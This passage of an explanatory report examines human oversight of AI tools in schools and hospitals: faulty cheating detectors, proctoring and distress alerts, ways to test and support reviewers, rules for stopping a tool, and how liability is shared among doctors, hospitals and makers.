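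*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that emails and other documents suggest the university regularly relied on the AI detector's report alone. One trainee paramedic received a report that attributed 84% of his essay to AI. When he asked for more evidence, the university sent him the same essay without the report's highlighting. Staff also asked students for their notes and internet search histories to rule out AI use, a practice the university says it has stopped.

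The accusations did harm even when the university later dropped them. A nursing student waited six months to clear her name, and her transcript meanwhile read "results withheld". She believes this is partly why she did not get a graduate job. ACU found the detector ineffective and abandoned it in March 2025, more than a year after learning of problems with it.

Nobody can work out the detector's error rate from ACU's records. The university dismissed a quarter of referrals, but some of those students may have cheated, some innocent students may have given up, and many referrals did not come from the detector.

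A careful written policy on AI detection does not guarantee a fair hearing. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* calls a detector result "a prompt for further investigation", after which staff may ask the student to explain her argument or produce drafts. But UMSU, the university's student union, describes a hearing at which the only question was why the student thought the writing might have been flagged as AI-generated. Honest students usually can't answer that because they don't know how the detector works.

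In England and Wales, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews students' complaints against universities, expects the university to prove misconduct rather than the student to disprove it. For school and vocational qualifications, Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), an April advice note that creates no new requirements, advises awarding organisations to use detection tools "as sources of evidence rather than as sole determinants" and to consider false positives and false negatives. It also warns that moderators who concentrate on catching AI use may have less attention for the rest of their work.

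Courts have had few occasions to rule on detectors. In one well-known case, *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to suspend a high school's punishment of a pupil who had used AI in a history project. Turnitin had flagged the project, but the teacher also found stronger evidence, and the school could have made much of its case without the detector. The document's revision history showed that the pupil had spent about 52 minutes in it, while most of his classmates had spent seven to nine hours, and the project cited books that do not exist.

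### Watching students during remote exams

Remote proctoring software monitors a student's webcam, microphone and screen for signs of cheating. It may flag a second face, a voice, a glance away from the screen or a failure to detect the student's face. Each of these can have an innocent cause, such as a younger brother walking in. The EU AI Act will treat such systems as high-risk.

University staff are supposed to watch the exam recordings that proctoring software flags, but often nobody does. In 2021 ProctorU stopped selling proctoring that relied on AI alone, and said that universities had reviewed only about 11% of the sessions its software flagged. A flag that nobody reviews has no effect unless a lecturer treats the number of flags as proof of cheating.

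The flags may also miss cheating. In a 2021 experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, Bergmans and colleagues had 30 students sit an exam monitored by the proctoring software Proctorio and told six of them to cheat. The software flagged none of the six, and a person who checked the recordings caught one. The experiment was small, and proctoring may still deter students who believe it works.

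Courts and regulators have mostly considered privacy and discrimination. In *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), a federal court in Ohio held that a public university had carried out an unreasonable search by making a student show his bedroom on camera before a test. Italy's data-protection authority fined Bocconi University €200,000 in 2021 over its proctoring software, partly for processing biometric data without a proper legal basis. But Dutch courts let the University of Amsterdam use Proctorio during the pandemic.

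In the leading case on bias, Robin Pocornie, a Black student at VU Amsterdam, said that the proctoring software Proctorio had trouble finding her face unless she shone a lamp on it. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume discrimination, so the university had to disprove it. In 2023 the Institute decided that the university had done so in her case, but faulted how it had handled her complaint. The decision does not show that proctoring software in general is free of bias. Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022) found that another product was more likely to flag students with darker skin at an American university.

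### Alerts about distress

Many American schools use software that scans what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm or violence. At some software companies, an employee reads the flagged passage before the school is alerted. The school's contact, often a counsellor or head teacher, gets an email, or a phone call if the danger seems immediate. The EU's ban on emotion recognition in schools probably does not cover this kind of scanning.

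The system is weakest at night, when pupils write a lot and counsellors are asleep. If the school's contacts do not answer, the company or the school may ask the police to visit the pupil's home. In December 2024, *The New York Times* reported on the benefits and drawbacks of these visits in Neosho, Missouri. Officers responded to an alert about a girl who had already taken an overdose, and she survived. Police visited another family at night over a poem their daughter had written years earlier.

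False alarms are common. The Associated Press found that the software Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and that school officials considered almost two-thirds of them of no concern. This rate is worse than in the detector example, but it takes a counsellor only a few minutes to ask a healthy pupil how she is doing. A police visit is much more frightening. Pupils who know that an alert can lead to a police visit may also stop writing about how they feel, which would leave the software with fewer signs of distress to detect.

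No one knows how many lives the alerts save. Schools can count the pupils they reached after an alert, but they cannot tell how many would have harmed themselves without it or found help another way. RAND researchers concluded in 2023 that evidence on the benefits and risks was scarce.

### Nevada's ban, and schools without a counsellor

Since July 2025, the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) has forbidden public schools to use AI to perform the mental-health duties of a school counsellor, psychologist or social worker. Staff may still use it for administrative work such as scheduling and organising notes. The law also required the state's education department to write a policy for staff who use AI while counselling pupils, including a way to examine the AI's accuracy and effectiveness.

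*Use of Artificial Intelligence by Specialized Instructional Support Personnel* (Wakefield, 2026) sets out the department's policy, which allows only administrative uses. The policy specifically prohibits judging from a journal entry whether a pupil is angry or depressed, scoring a pupil's likelihood of self-harm, and generating advice for a pupil. Each district must keep a register of the tools it allows and its reasons. The register is a weak substitute for the examination the law called for, because it can show why a district approved a tool but not whether the tool works.

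It is unclear whether the ban covers monitoring software run by a district's IT staff. The memo concerns counselling staff, but it also states that AI "should never be used to judge or assess a student's mental state", and a self-harm alert comes close to doing that. Software that only checks for words on a forbidden list might not be covered, since the law defines AI as a system that infers how to generate its outputs.

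The best argument against the ban is that some pupils have no counsellor to go to. The American School Counselor Association recommends one counsellor for every 250 pupils, but the national average in 2023–24 was one for every 376. In February 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* described Sonny, a text service for pupils in nine school districts, in which AI suggests replies and a small team of people decides what to send. It ran from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m., far longer than a school counsellor works. Nevada's policy appears to rule out such a service in schools, because AI generates the replies even if a person approves them.

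*Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, from the Reason Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, argues that the law could deny people a safe and effective treatment. Nobody has yet shown that these tools are safe and effective for children in crisis, so Nevada has good reason to be careful. But the state would learn more by allowing supervised trials in schools without counsellors and comparing the pupils' outcomes with those at similar schools. A service that promises help at night would also need a qualified person on duty then, or a pupil may wait for an answer instead of calling a crisis line.

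### What should happen before anyone has checked?

A flag starts an inquiry if the person who receives it looks for evidence that could clear the student, and the student suffers no penalty in the meantime. ACU broke the second condition by withholding the nursing student's results. Checking the essay with another detector does not meet the first condition, because detectors trained on similar texts may make the same mistake. Asking the student to explain her argument is better, because her answer could count for or against her. If an institution penalises a student because of a flag without any real inquiry, data-protection law may treat the penalty as an automated decision, even if a person signed the letter.

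Schools have to act on some flags before investigating them. A message about an overdose needs an immediate response, even though it may turn out to be song lyrics. The school can still start with a step that does little harm if the flag is wrong, such as calling the parents, and send the police only if nobody answers or the danger is plainly immediate. A dropout flag can likewise justify offering tutoring with hardly any checking, because a pupil who doesn't need it can say no. Moving that pupil to a lower set because of the same flag would be much harder to defend.

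## How can a hospital or school make oversight real?

A hospital or school can make oversight real by giving reviewers the conditions they need, testing whether they catch errors, and being ready to run without the tool. Some critics doubt this can work because they think oversight rules require people to do something they cannot do.

### The case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green expects little protection from any of them. In most of the studies he reviews, people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they follow poor advice and reject good advice.

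He also argues that the rules make faulty tools look acceptable. A health authority that would never let a mediocre triage tool decide alone may buy it once a nurse has to sign each result, although her signature does not improve the tool. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult a score that predicts reoffending. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and that if it does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

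Abulibdeh and colleagues made a similar case about medicine in *The Lancet* in June 2026. According to Pakenham-Walsh's (2026) summary for a global health forum, they consider the human in the loop more a symbol of safety than a protection. They argue that working constraints prevent clinicians from questioning the AI's output properly, and that a single reviewer cannot see harms that fall on particular groups of patients.

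Green would replace these rules with "institutional oversight." Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to show in writing that the decision suits an algorithm, that the algorithm is trustworthy, and that experiments support any human oversight it plans. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

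Green defines human oversight narrowly, as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm gives a particular result. His evidence therefore counts against relying on case-by-case review, but not against audits or stop buttons, and he wants agencies to keep monitoring their algorithms. The evidence on case-by-case review is also mixed. He cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors, and he calls it an open question how much oversight could improve with better design.

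Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen also think that involving a clinician is not enough by itself, but they want to repair oversight. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, they want clinicians to have knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Hospitals would have to build these into the work from the time they buy the system.

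Green's proposal also has problems. A primary school cannot run experiments on a marking tool, and a council vote can make a bad tool look respectable as easily as a staff member's signature can. But he is right to put the burden of proof on the institution. A hospital that relies on its nurses to catch a tool's mistakes should have evidence that they do. Vendors or national bodies could produce some of this evidence for schools.

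### What do reviewers need?

**Time per case.** Suppose the officer who confirms 200 physiotherapy scores a day gets three minutes for each instead of one. The batch then takes ten hours of staff time instead of three hours and 20 minutes. More time does not guarantee better review. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had more than 12 minutes per case and still did much worse when the advice contained planted errors.

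Services can free up time for oversight by spending less of it on low-risk work. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests that an audit afterwards may be enough for administrative tasks, while decisions about diagnosis and treatment need checks beforehand. Services also need to count the hours review takes. In a survey by Black Book Research (2026), a market-research firm, 59% of frequent AI users said they spent at least half an hour a day supervising or correcting AI, and 82% of respondents said nobody tracked this time. These figures come from a press release for a report, so they are only a rough guide.

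A reviewer needs to see the referral letter, scan or essay itself. An explanation of the AI's output is a poor substitute because it usually gives reasons for the output, whereas the letter may contain a fact that counts against it. Green cites studies in which explanations did not help people use predictions better and sometimes made them trust wrong predictions more. In another study, people who could see how a model worked became worse at catching its errors.

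Real oversight mostly takes reading time, plus some record-keeping. Knight recommends keeping the exact data, rules and recommendation from the time of each decision. Otherwise, if the patient's file later changes, an auditor cannot tell what information the reviewer had.

Knowing the work seems to help reviewers oversee AI more reliably than a course on AI does. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, while Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. A hospital should therefore assign review to people who could do the case without the tool. This is difficult because experienced staff are usually the ones in short supply, and they must keep doing some cases without the tool to stay in practice.

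**Authority to override the output.** *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, although an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and potentially harmful care. She is free to override it, but accepting it is much easier. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a late diagnosis if the tool was right.

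If a hospital asks reviewers to explain why they override the AI, it can sometimes ask for a short reason when they agree as well, so that agreeing is not always less work. It should not punish a reviewer for an override that turns out to be wrong if the reviewer had good reasons for it. But it still has to check how reviewers use their authority. Green reports that American judges often overrode algorithmic advice to release defendants before trial, and that they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

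Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they first made their own preliminary decision, and the experiment with trainee teachers suggests the same. But Kenyan clinicians who had already written down a plan rejected a lot of good advice. Deciding first probably protects people from bad advice but also leads them to reject some good advice.

Having the reviewer record her own decision before she sees the output also takes as long as an unaided decision. A reasonable compromise is to do this for a random tenth of cases and for all of the most dangerous decisions. If an unaided decision takes the officer three minutes and a confirmation takes one, hiding 20 of her 200 daily scores adds 40 minutes to her day. It also gives the authority a record of what she decides without help.

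### How can a service test its reviewers?

The most direct way to test oversight is to plant errors. A hospital takes past cases with known answers, attaches wrong AI outputs to some of them and mixes them into the queue. Some of the test cases should have correct outputs, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score. The software must withdraw each test case as soon as the reviewer has dealt with it, so that a planted dose never reaches a patient.

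Exam boards in England already check human markers by mixing in "seed" scripts that senior examiners have marked, and they can stop an examiner whose marks differ too much from the senior examiners' marks. A board could test the people who oversee a marking engine in a similar way, by showing them a seed script with a wrong proposed mark.

The test should record what reviewers decide, not whether they noticed anything odd. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians worked through written neurocritical-care cases with AI advice. The physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the researchers had steered the advice towards a harmful choice, compared with 2.0% when the researchers had not manipulated it. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation, but about half of the targeted decisions still avoided the harm.

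Small tests are an imprecise measure of individual performance. If a nurse catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The results are more useful when combined for a whole team and used to improve how it works. Staff should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests.

Planted errors cover only the mistakes that someone thought of. Blind second reading can reveal others. A second professional decides the same case without seeing the tool's output or the first person's decision.

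Suppose a second reader reviews 200 referrals and disagrees with the software on 30. The officer had confirmed the software's score in 27 of those 30. Senior clinicians then study the 30 cases and find that the software was wrong in 15. The officer must have confirmed at least 12 of the wrong scores, because there were only 3 she didn't confirm.

This method requires a second reading of every sampled case, and it misses any error that both the software and the second reader make. With essays, a disagreement may be a difference of opinion. Disagreements are still useful when nobody is at fault. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps Into a Deployment-Derived AI Readiness Preimplementation Checklist for NHS Health Care Providers* describes an NHS trust that studied where its clinicians and a fracture-detection tool disagreed. The trust used what it learned from this and other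 projects to write a checklist for introducing AI.

### What can an override rate show?

Override rates are much easier to collect than the results of these tests but, like the physiotherapy officer's two changed scores, they mean little by themselves. The table shows four invented clinics, each with 1,000 outputs.

| Clinic | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Override rate | Errors left |
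|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2% | 4 |
| B | 200 | 16 | 4 | 2% | 188 |
| C | 200 | 160 | 40 | 20% | 80 |
| D | 20 | 4 | 196 | 20% | 212 |

A regulator who worries about rubber-stamping might investigate clinics A and B equally, although A's reviewers are excellent and B's catch almost no errors. The high rate is just as ambiguous. Clinic C's reviewers more than halve the errors of a poor tool, while D's make a good tool's results worse, leaving D with the worst service of the four.

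Even clinic C should not be satisfied with a tool that is wrong one time in five. Green, like the EDPS, thinks that a tool people often have to override needs improving or dropping.

To tell these clinics apart, a service has to find out what happened afterwards, both when staff overrode the tool and when they accepted its output. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends tracking override rates together with patient outcomes and breaking the results down by group, because a tool can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital or on one generation of equipment.

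Hospitals and schools often learn outcomes late. *Validation is not enough* notes that hospitals typically need days or weeks to establish whether a patient had sepsis. In the meantime, they can watch how often alerts fire, how long staff take to act on them and how much data is missing. A sudden change in these figures is a reason to investigate, though it does not show whether the staff or the system was right. Schools may have to wait years to learn whether a dropout warning was correct.

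Many hospitals do not have the records to begin with. In the Black Book survey, 84% said that they did not consistently capture overrides.

### How many clean cases are enough?

If a sample of *n* outputs contains no errors, the service can be 95% confident that the tool's error rate is below about 3/*n*. That means below about 1% for a sample of 300, and below about 0.1% for a sample of 3,000.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random outputs are all correct is

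(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A tool that is wrong 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 4.9%, of making no errors in 300 cases, and a worse tool has a smaller chance. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

A regional service that handles 50,000 referrals a year could still get almost 500 wrong with an error rate just below 1%. If the checkers find a single error in the 300 cases, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6%. The rule also assumes that they notice every error in the sample. If they notice only 60% of errors, finding none in the sample supports only the claim that the rate is below about 1.7%.

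The sample must also be random, and the tool and the patients must stay much the same, so a major software update means starting again. Results for a small group are much less certain. If 15 of the 300 essays come from pupils who are still learning the language, finding no errors in those 15 suggests only that the error rate for such pupils is below about 20%.

Random samples are nearly useless for catching rare, serious errors. Suppose software proposes a dose ten times too high once in every 5,000 prescriptions. A random sample of 300 has about a 6% chance of including one. The hospital would need to check 15,000 prescriptions without finding such an error to support the claim that the rate is below one in 5,000, and patients could receive wrong doses in the meantime.

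The hospital therefore needs targeted checks as well. It can list the errors that would do the most damage and look for them where they are likely to occur. For example, a pharmacist could check every large dose change for patients with failing kidneys, and a nurse could read every low-priority referral that mentions chest pain. An exam board could have an examiner read every long script that got a very low mark. A simple program can do some of these checks, for example by blocking any dose above a fixed limit. The service has to keep these results separate from the random sample, because cases chosen for their danger do not show how often the tool is wrong overall.

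Hospitals could also learn about rare errors sooner by pooling their results. In 2025, the Coalition for Health AI, an American industry group, planned a registry in which health systems would use the same measures to report how a tool performed locally (Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*). Ten hospitals with 300 clean cases each could combine them into a sample of 3,000, provided they use the same version of the tool in much the same way.

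### What do services do after launch?

Hospitals seem to put more work into testing AI tools before launch than after. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports on interviews with 27 American health care leaders in May and June 2026. Among organisations that had bought outside AI tools, 92% had evaluated them, although some took "validation" to mean only that the workflow functioned. Only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated data platform or environment for testing.

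A silent trial is a good way to test a tool before launch. The tool runs on real cases in the place where staff will use it, but the clinical team does not see its output. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports a review of such trials, which found that some measured things of no clinical use. No formal guidelines exist for running them. A silent trial also cannot show whether reviewers catch the tool's errors, because they do not see its output, so a hospital still has to check this after launch.

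*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all of the projects had involved clinicians during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool once it was in use.

Yesil's conclusion that human oversight vanishes when the software goes live goes further than the finding. Researchers may not have reported every arrangement, and doctors may have kept approving each output even if nobody asked them how well the tool was working. Twelve is also a small number of studies. But the finding fits the guidance that developers receive. Evans (2026) examined 32 publications that advise on developing and evaluating decision-support software, and none suggested involving health professionals in monitoring it after launch.

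The evidence on which kind of monitoring works is not much better. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the field, found that the strongest evidence on live monitoring came from a few studies, mostly in rich countries and weighted towards radiology and other technically mature services. Hospitals also cannot assume that someone else has tested whether a tool helps patients. The FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices by December 2025. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could find only three whose evaluations covered outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

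Education has similar gaps. Universities did not review most of ProctorU's flags, Wisconsin did not systematically record how schools used its dropout scores, and in Massachusetts it was a teacher who found the faulty essay scores.

### When should a service stop using a tool?

A service should decide before launch what would make it suspend a tool. Once staff depend on the software, they may treat each mistake as bad luck and never add them up. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* recommends setting triggers in advance for retraining, restricting or withdrawing a tool, and *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* says the rules should specify who may pause it. The triggers below are examples, and each service would need to choose its own.

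| What happens | What the service does | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| The software proposes a dose ten times too high | Stops using it for doses and rechecks recent ones | Any clinician on duty |
| Reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted errors | Cuts their caseload and has them decide before they see the output | The head of the service |
| The vendor updates the software, or the hospital buys a new scanner | Runs the tool silently until it passes a local test | The clinical safety officer |
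| A marking tool is harsher than teachers on pupils still learning the language | Has teachers mark those pupils' work and check their earlier marks | The head of department |

Stopping a tool should be easier than restarting it. A nurse who sees something dangerous at night cannot wait for a committee, and an unnecessary stop usually means only a few hours of slower work. In an emergency department even a slowdown may be dangerous, so staff there need a backup they can use at once. Abulibdeh and colleagues would also give a community-owned body the power to suspend harmful systems. Such a body could act on slow harms to a particular group that no single nurse would notice, but nurses would still need the power to stop a tool themselves.

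The decision to restart or to adopt a new version should also follow written rules. Researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet published a framework for this, AEGIS, in October 2026. According to Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, AEGIS gives a new version one of four results: approval, conditional approval, referral for clinical review, or rejection. A separate alarm can go off if the version already in use shows signs of trouble.

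A stop rule is little use if the service cannot run without the tool. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* calls for a rollback plan before high-risk tools go into use. If an update caused the fault, the hospital may be able to return to the previous version, but otherwise people have to do the tool's work.

Suppose a clinic gets 1,000 referrals a week. Confirming the software's scores takes one minute per referral, or about 17 hours a week. Reading the referrals without the software takes five minutes each, or about 83 hours. If the clinic has kept only 30 hours of staff time, it can read just 360 referrals a week by hand, so it needs to know in advance which ones to read first and where it can borrow staff. It should also practise working without the software, for instance one day a month, which helps staff keep their skills.

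Some services have already given up most of their spare capacity. Texas expected its scoring engine to replace more than 4,000 temporary scorers. If the engine failed during a test season, the state could hardly hire and train that many people in a week, so it would probably have to publish the results late. Schools that use those results to place pupils should plan for that delay.

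## Who answers when a supervised tool causes harm?

The professional who accepted a tool's output usually answers to her regulator, but her employer is more likely to pay any compensation. The maker may also have to pay if the tool was defective. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, warns that people often confuse these kinds of accountability. In one project it covers, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed diagnoses.

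### What do professional bodies expect?

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, holds them responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. Its *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* does not distinguish between following a tool's advice and rejecting it, so a doctor answers for her decision either way. The GMC also expects developers and employers to remain responsible for how they created, tested and updated the tool. But the GMC regulates individuals, so it can act against a doctor but not against a software company or a hospital.

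The pharmacy regulator for England, Scotland and Wales takes a similar view, according to Pharmacy Business. Pharmacists are personally accountable for their decisions, and pharmacy owners should check that a tool is safe and suits its purpose. This regulator also registers pharmacies, so it has some power over their owners.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license and discipline doctors in the United States. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) is more specific than the GMC's guidance. Under the FSMB guidance, a doctor who follows a tool's recommendation should be able to give her own rationale, and following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. If she rejects the recommendation, she should document why and be ready to defend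 her choice if the patient comes to harm, generally on the grounds that following the advice would not have met the standard of care.

That last expectation is too strict. Two treatments can both be acceptable, and a patient may prefer the one the tool ranked second. The word "generally" allows this, but a cautious doctor might follow the tool anyway to avoid an argument.

The FSMB also expects doctors to offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how a tool reached its output, even if the software is too complex to explain. For a language model, that interpretation would often be a guess. It would make more sense to ask doctors to explain only why the recommendation suits the patient.

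The report only makes recommendations, but the boards that FSMB represents can take away a doctor's licence. In July 2026, Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) objected that clinicians carry professional liability while AI companies try to avoid it. It calls for boards to require records of when clinicians override AI, although such records alone are weak evidence of careful checking. In May, FSMB (2026) had already set up a working group on tools that treat patients with little or no supervision by a doctor.

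*The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, a framework the American Medical Association published in August 2026, keeps clinical judgement and accountability with doctors. It does not allocate legal liability or set separate rules for when doctors follow an AI tool's advice and when they reject it.

The AMA's earlier policy, *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, adopted in November 2024, is more useful here. It would place liability on whoever is best able to know the risks and prevent the harm. Under the policy, a hospital should be liable if it requires doctors to use a tool and this prevents them from reducing the risk. Makers of autonomous tools should accept liability for the tools' failures, and doctors should not be liable for a tool's performance if they had no reason to know of a problem. This division is sensible, but it also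 suits the doctors the AMA represents, and courts do not have to follow it.

In England, a teacher shares responsibility with her school for what she produces with AI. The Teaching Regulation Agency deals only with serious misconduct, so a teacher who confirms one wrong mark would normally answer to her head teacher.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how blame for the failure of a complex system can fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many accounts blamed the operators, but a light on their control panel had suggested that a valve was shut when it was stuck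 open.

Suppose a hospital gives a doctor 15 seconds to confirm each chest X-ray that software has marked as normal, or 240 an hour. Even a very careful doctor could not examine them properly at that pace, and this one misses a small tumour. Elish's idea fits this case well, because the hospital chose the pace and the maker built the tool, but the doctor's name is on the result.

She did have some control, though. She knew that 15 seconds was not enough, and the GMC expects doctors to raise concerns about systems that may put patients at risk. If she said nothing about the pace, it would be fair to hold her responsible for her silence, but not for missing that tumour. If she warned the hospital and it changed nothing, most of the responsibility is the hospital's. *AI in the NHS must support doctors* (Nazem, 2026) reports concern that poorly introduced tools could leave clinicians responsible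 for errors in AI outputs.

A teacher whose school makes her use a marking tool can protect pupils if she has time to read each essay and is allowed to change the mark. In that case, she should answer for any mark she confirms without reading the essay. But if the school gives her one evening to confirm 150 marks, she can't protect them, because reading each essay for five minutes would take more than 12 hours. She also has little control if the tool is an AI-text detector, because she has nothing to compare its result with.

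The American Medical Association's policy on compulsory tools would treat these cases differently too. It shifts liability only if the requirement to use the tool stops people from reducing the risk.

### Whom do people blame?

Juries decide many American malpractice cases, so researchers have tested how AI affects people's views of a radiologist's mistake. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists who had missed bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either detected the problem or missed it too, and participants either learned its error rate or did not.

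2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that participants were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had found what the radiologist missed, which increased the radiologist's legal risk. If the AI had missed it too, they were about as likely to side with the radiologist as when there was no AI.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged the radiologist less severely when they were told the AI's error rate. This is reasonable, because ignoring a flag looks much worse to someone who assumes flags are usually right. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show bleeding, and the software flags 18 of them along with 5% of the other 980. Of its 67 flags, 49 (73%) are false, so a good radiologist has to dismiss most of them.

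*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up study with 282 participants, varied how a radiologist read a scan. In every version, the AI flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, and the patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care if he had read the scan once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% if he had read it both before and after seeing the result. If the two groups were the same size, the margin of uncertainty on this 22-point difference is about 11 points either way.

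The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm in both versions. A second reading may well be worth the time, but this experiment gives hospitals a reason to add one even if it catches no errors.

People also blame the hospital. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that participants held a hospital more responsible for harm involving AI than for harm involving a doctor alone, and thought they would be more likely to complain or sue. The reaction was milder when the doctor had worked interactively with the AI. According to the University of Cambridge, patients felt more comfortable when doctors were clearly reviewing, interpreting and validating the AI's recommendations, so a signature alone is unlikely to reassure them.

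These results complicate Elish's account, because the blame did not stop at the nearest human. But the mock jurors judged only the radiologist, so their answers do not show how a real jury would divide blame between him, the hospital and the tool's maker. They also read only a short description of the case, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors.

### How do the doctor, hospital and maker share liability?

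Suppose software recommends twice the safe dose of a drug for a patient with failing kidneys. A hospital doctor approves the dose, and it injures the patient. The patient may have a claim against each party in the table.

| Party | What the patient generally has to prove | A likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | She fell below the standard of a reasonable doctor | Other competent doctors would have accepted the dose |
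| Hospital | Its employee was negligent, or it failed in its own duties, such as training | It chose a certified tool and trained its staff |
| Maker | The software was defective, or the maker was careless | The hospital used the software on patients whom the instructions exclude |

The NHS normally pays the damages when its hospital staff are negligent, so an NHS doctor has more reason to worry about losing her registration than about paying damages herself. American doctors usually have malpractice insurance. Many are not hospital employees, which can make it harder to hold the hospital liable for their mistakes.

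What counts as reasonable will change as AI improves. An article in Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, warns that a doctor who acts on inaccurate AI advice may be liable. The American Medical Association expects AI to become part of the standard of care in some specialties, and a doctor might then also have to defend a decision not to use it.

Claims about education are harder to win. American courts have generally refused to hear claims for "educational malpractice", partly because it is difficult to define good teaching and to prove what a pupil lost.

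### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim against a manufacturer. It covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable regardless of fault, as Inside Privacy explains. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. However, Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that claimants will have better access to evidence, and that courts may sometimes presume a defect or a causal link unless the manufacturer disproves it. For example, a court will presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

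The directive also weakens the argument that the doctor should have caught the error. If a defect and another person's mistake both contributed to an injury, the maker remains fully liable to the patient, although it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital. The maker could still argue that the software was not defective because the instructions told doctors to check every dose. But the court must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, and a maker can easily foresee that busy doctors will skim.

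Compensation under the directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not a lost opportunity by itself. A pupil who loses a university place because of a wrong mark would therefore have no claim under it unless the error also caused one of the covered kinds of harm.

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* attributes to a correction of the original text. A tool already on the market by then generally stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it later.

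Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt national laws, and some will probably be late. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* (2026) reported the first adoption around New Year. In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only about a third of countries had published draft bills. Others may have published drafts since, but a country without one in June had little time left to pass a law.

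In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally cannot rely on the directive itself to sue a private company. The courts would apply existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as possible.

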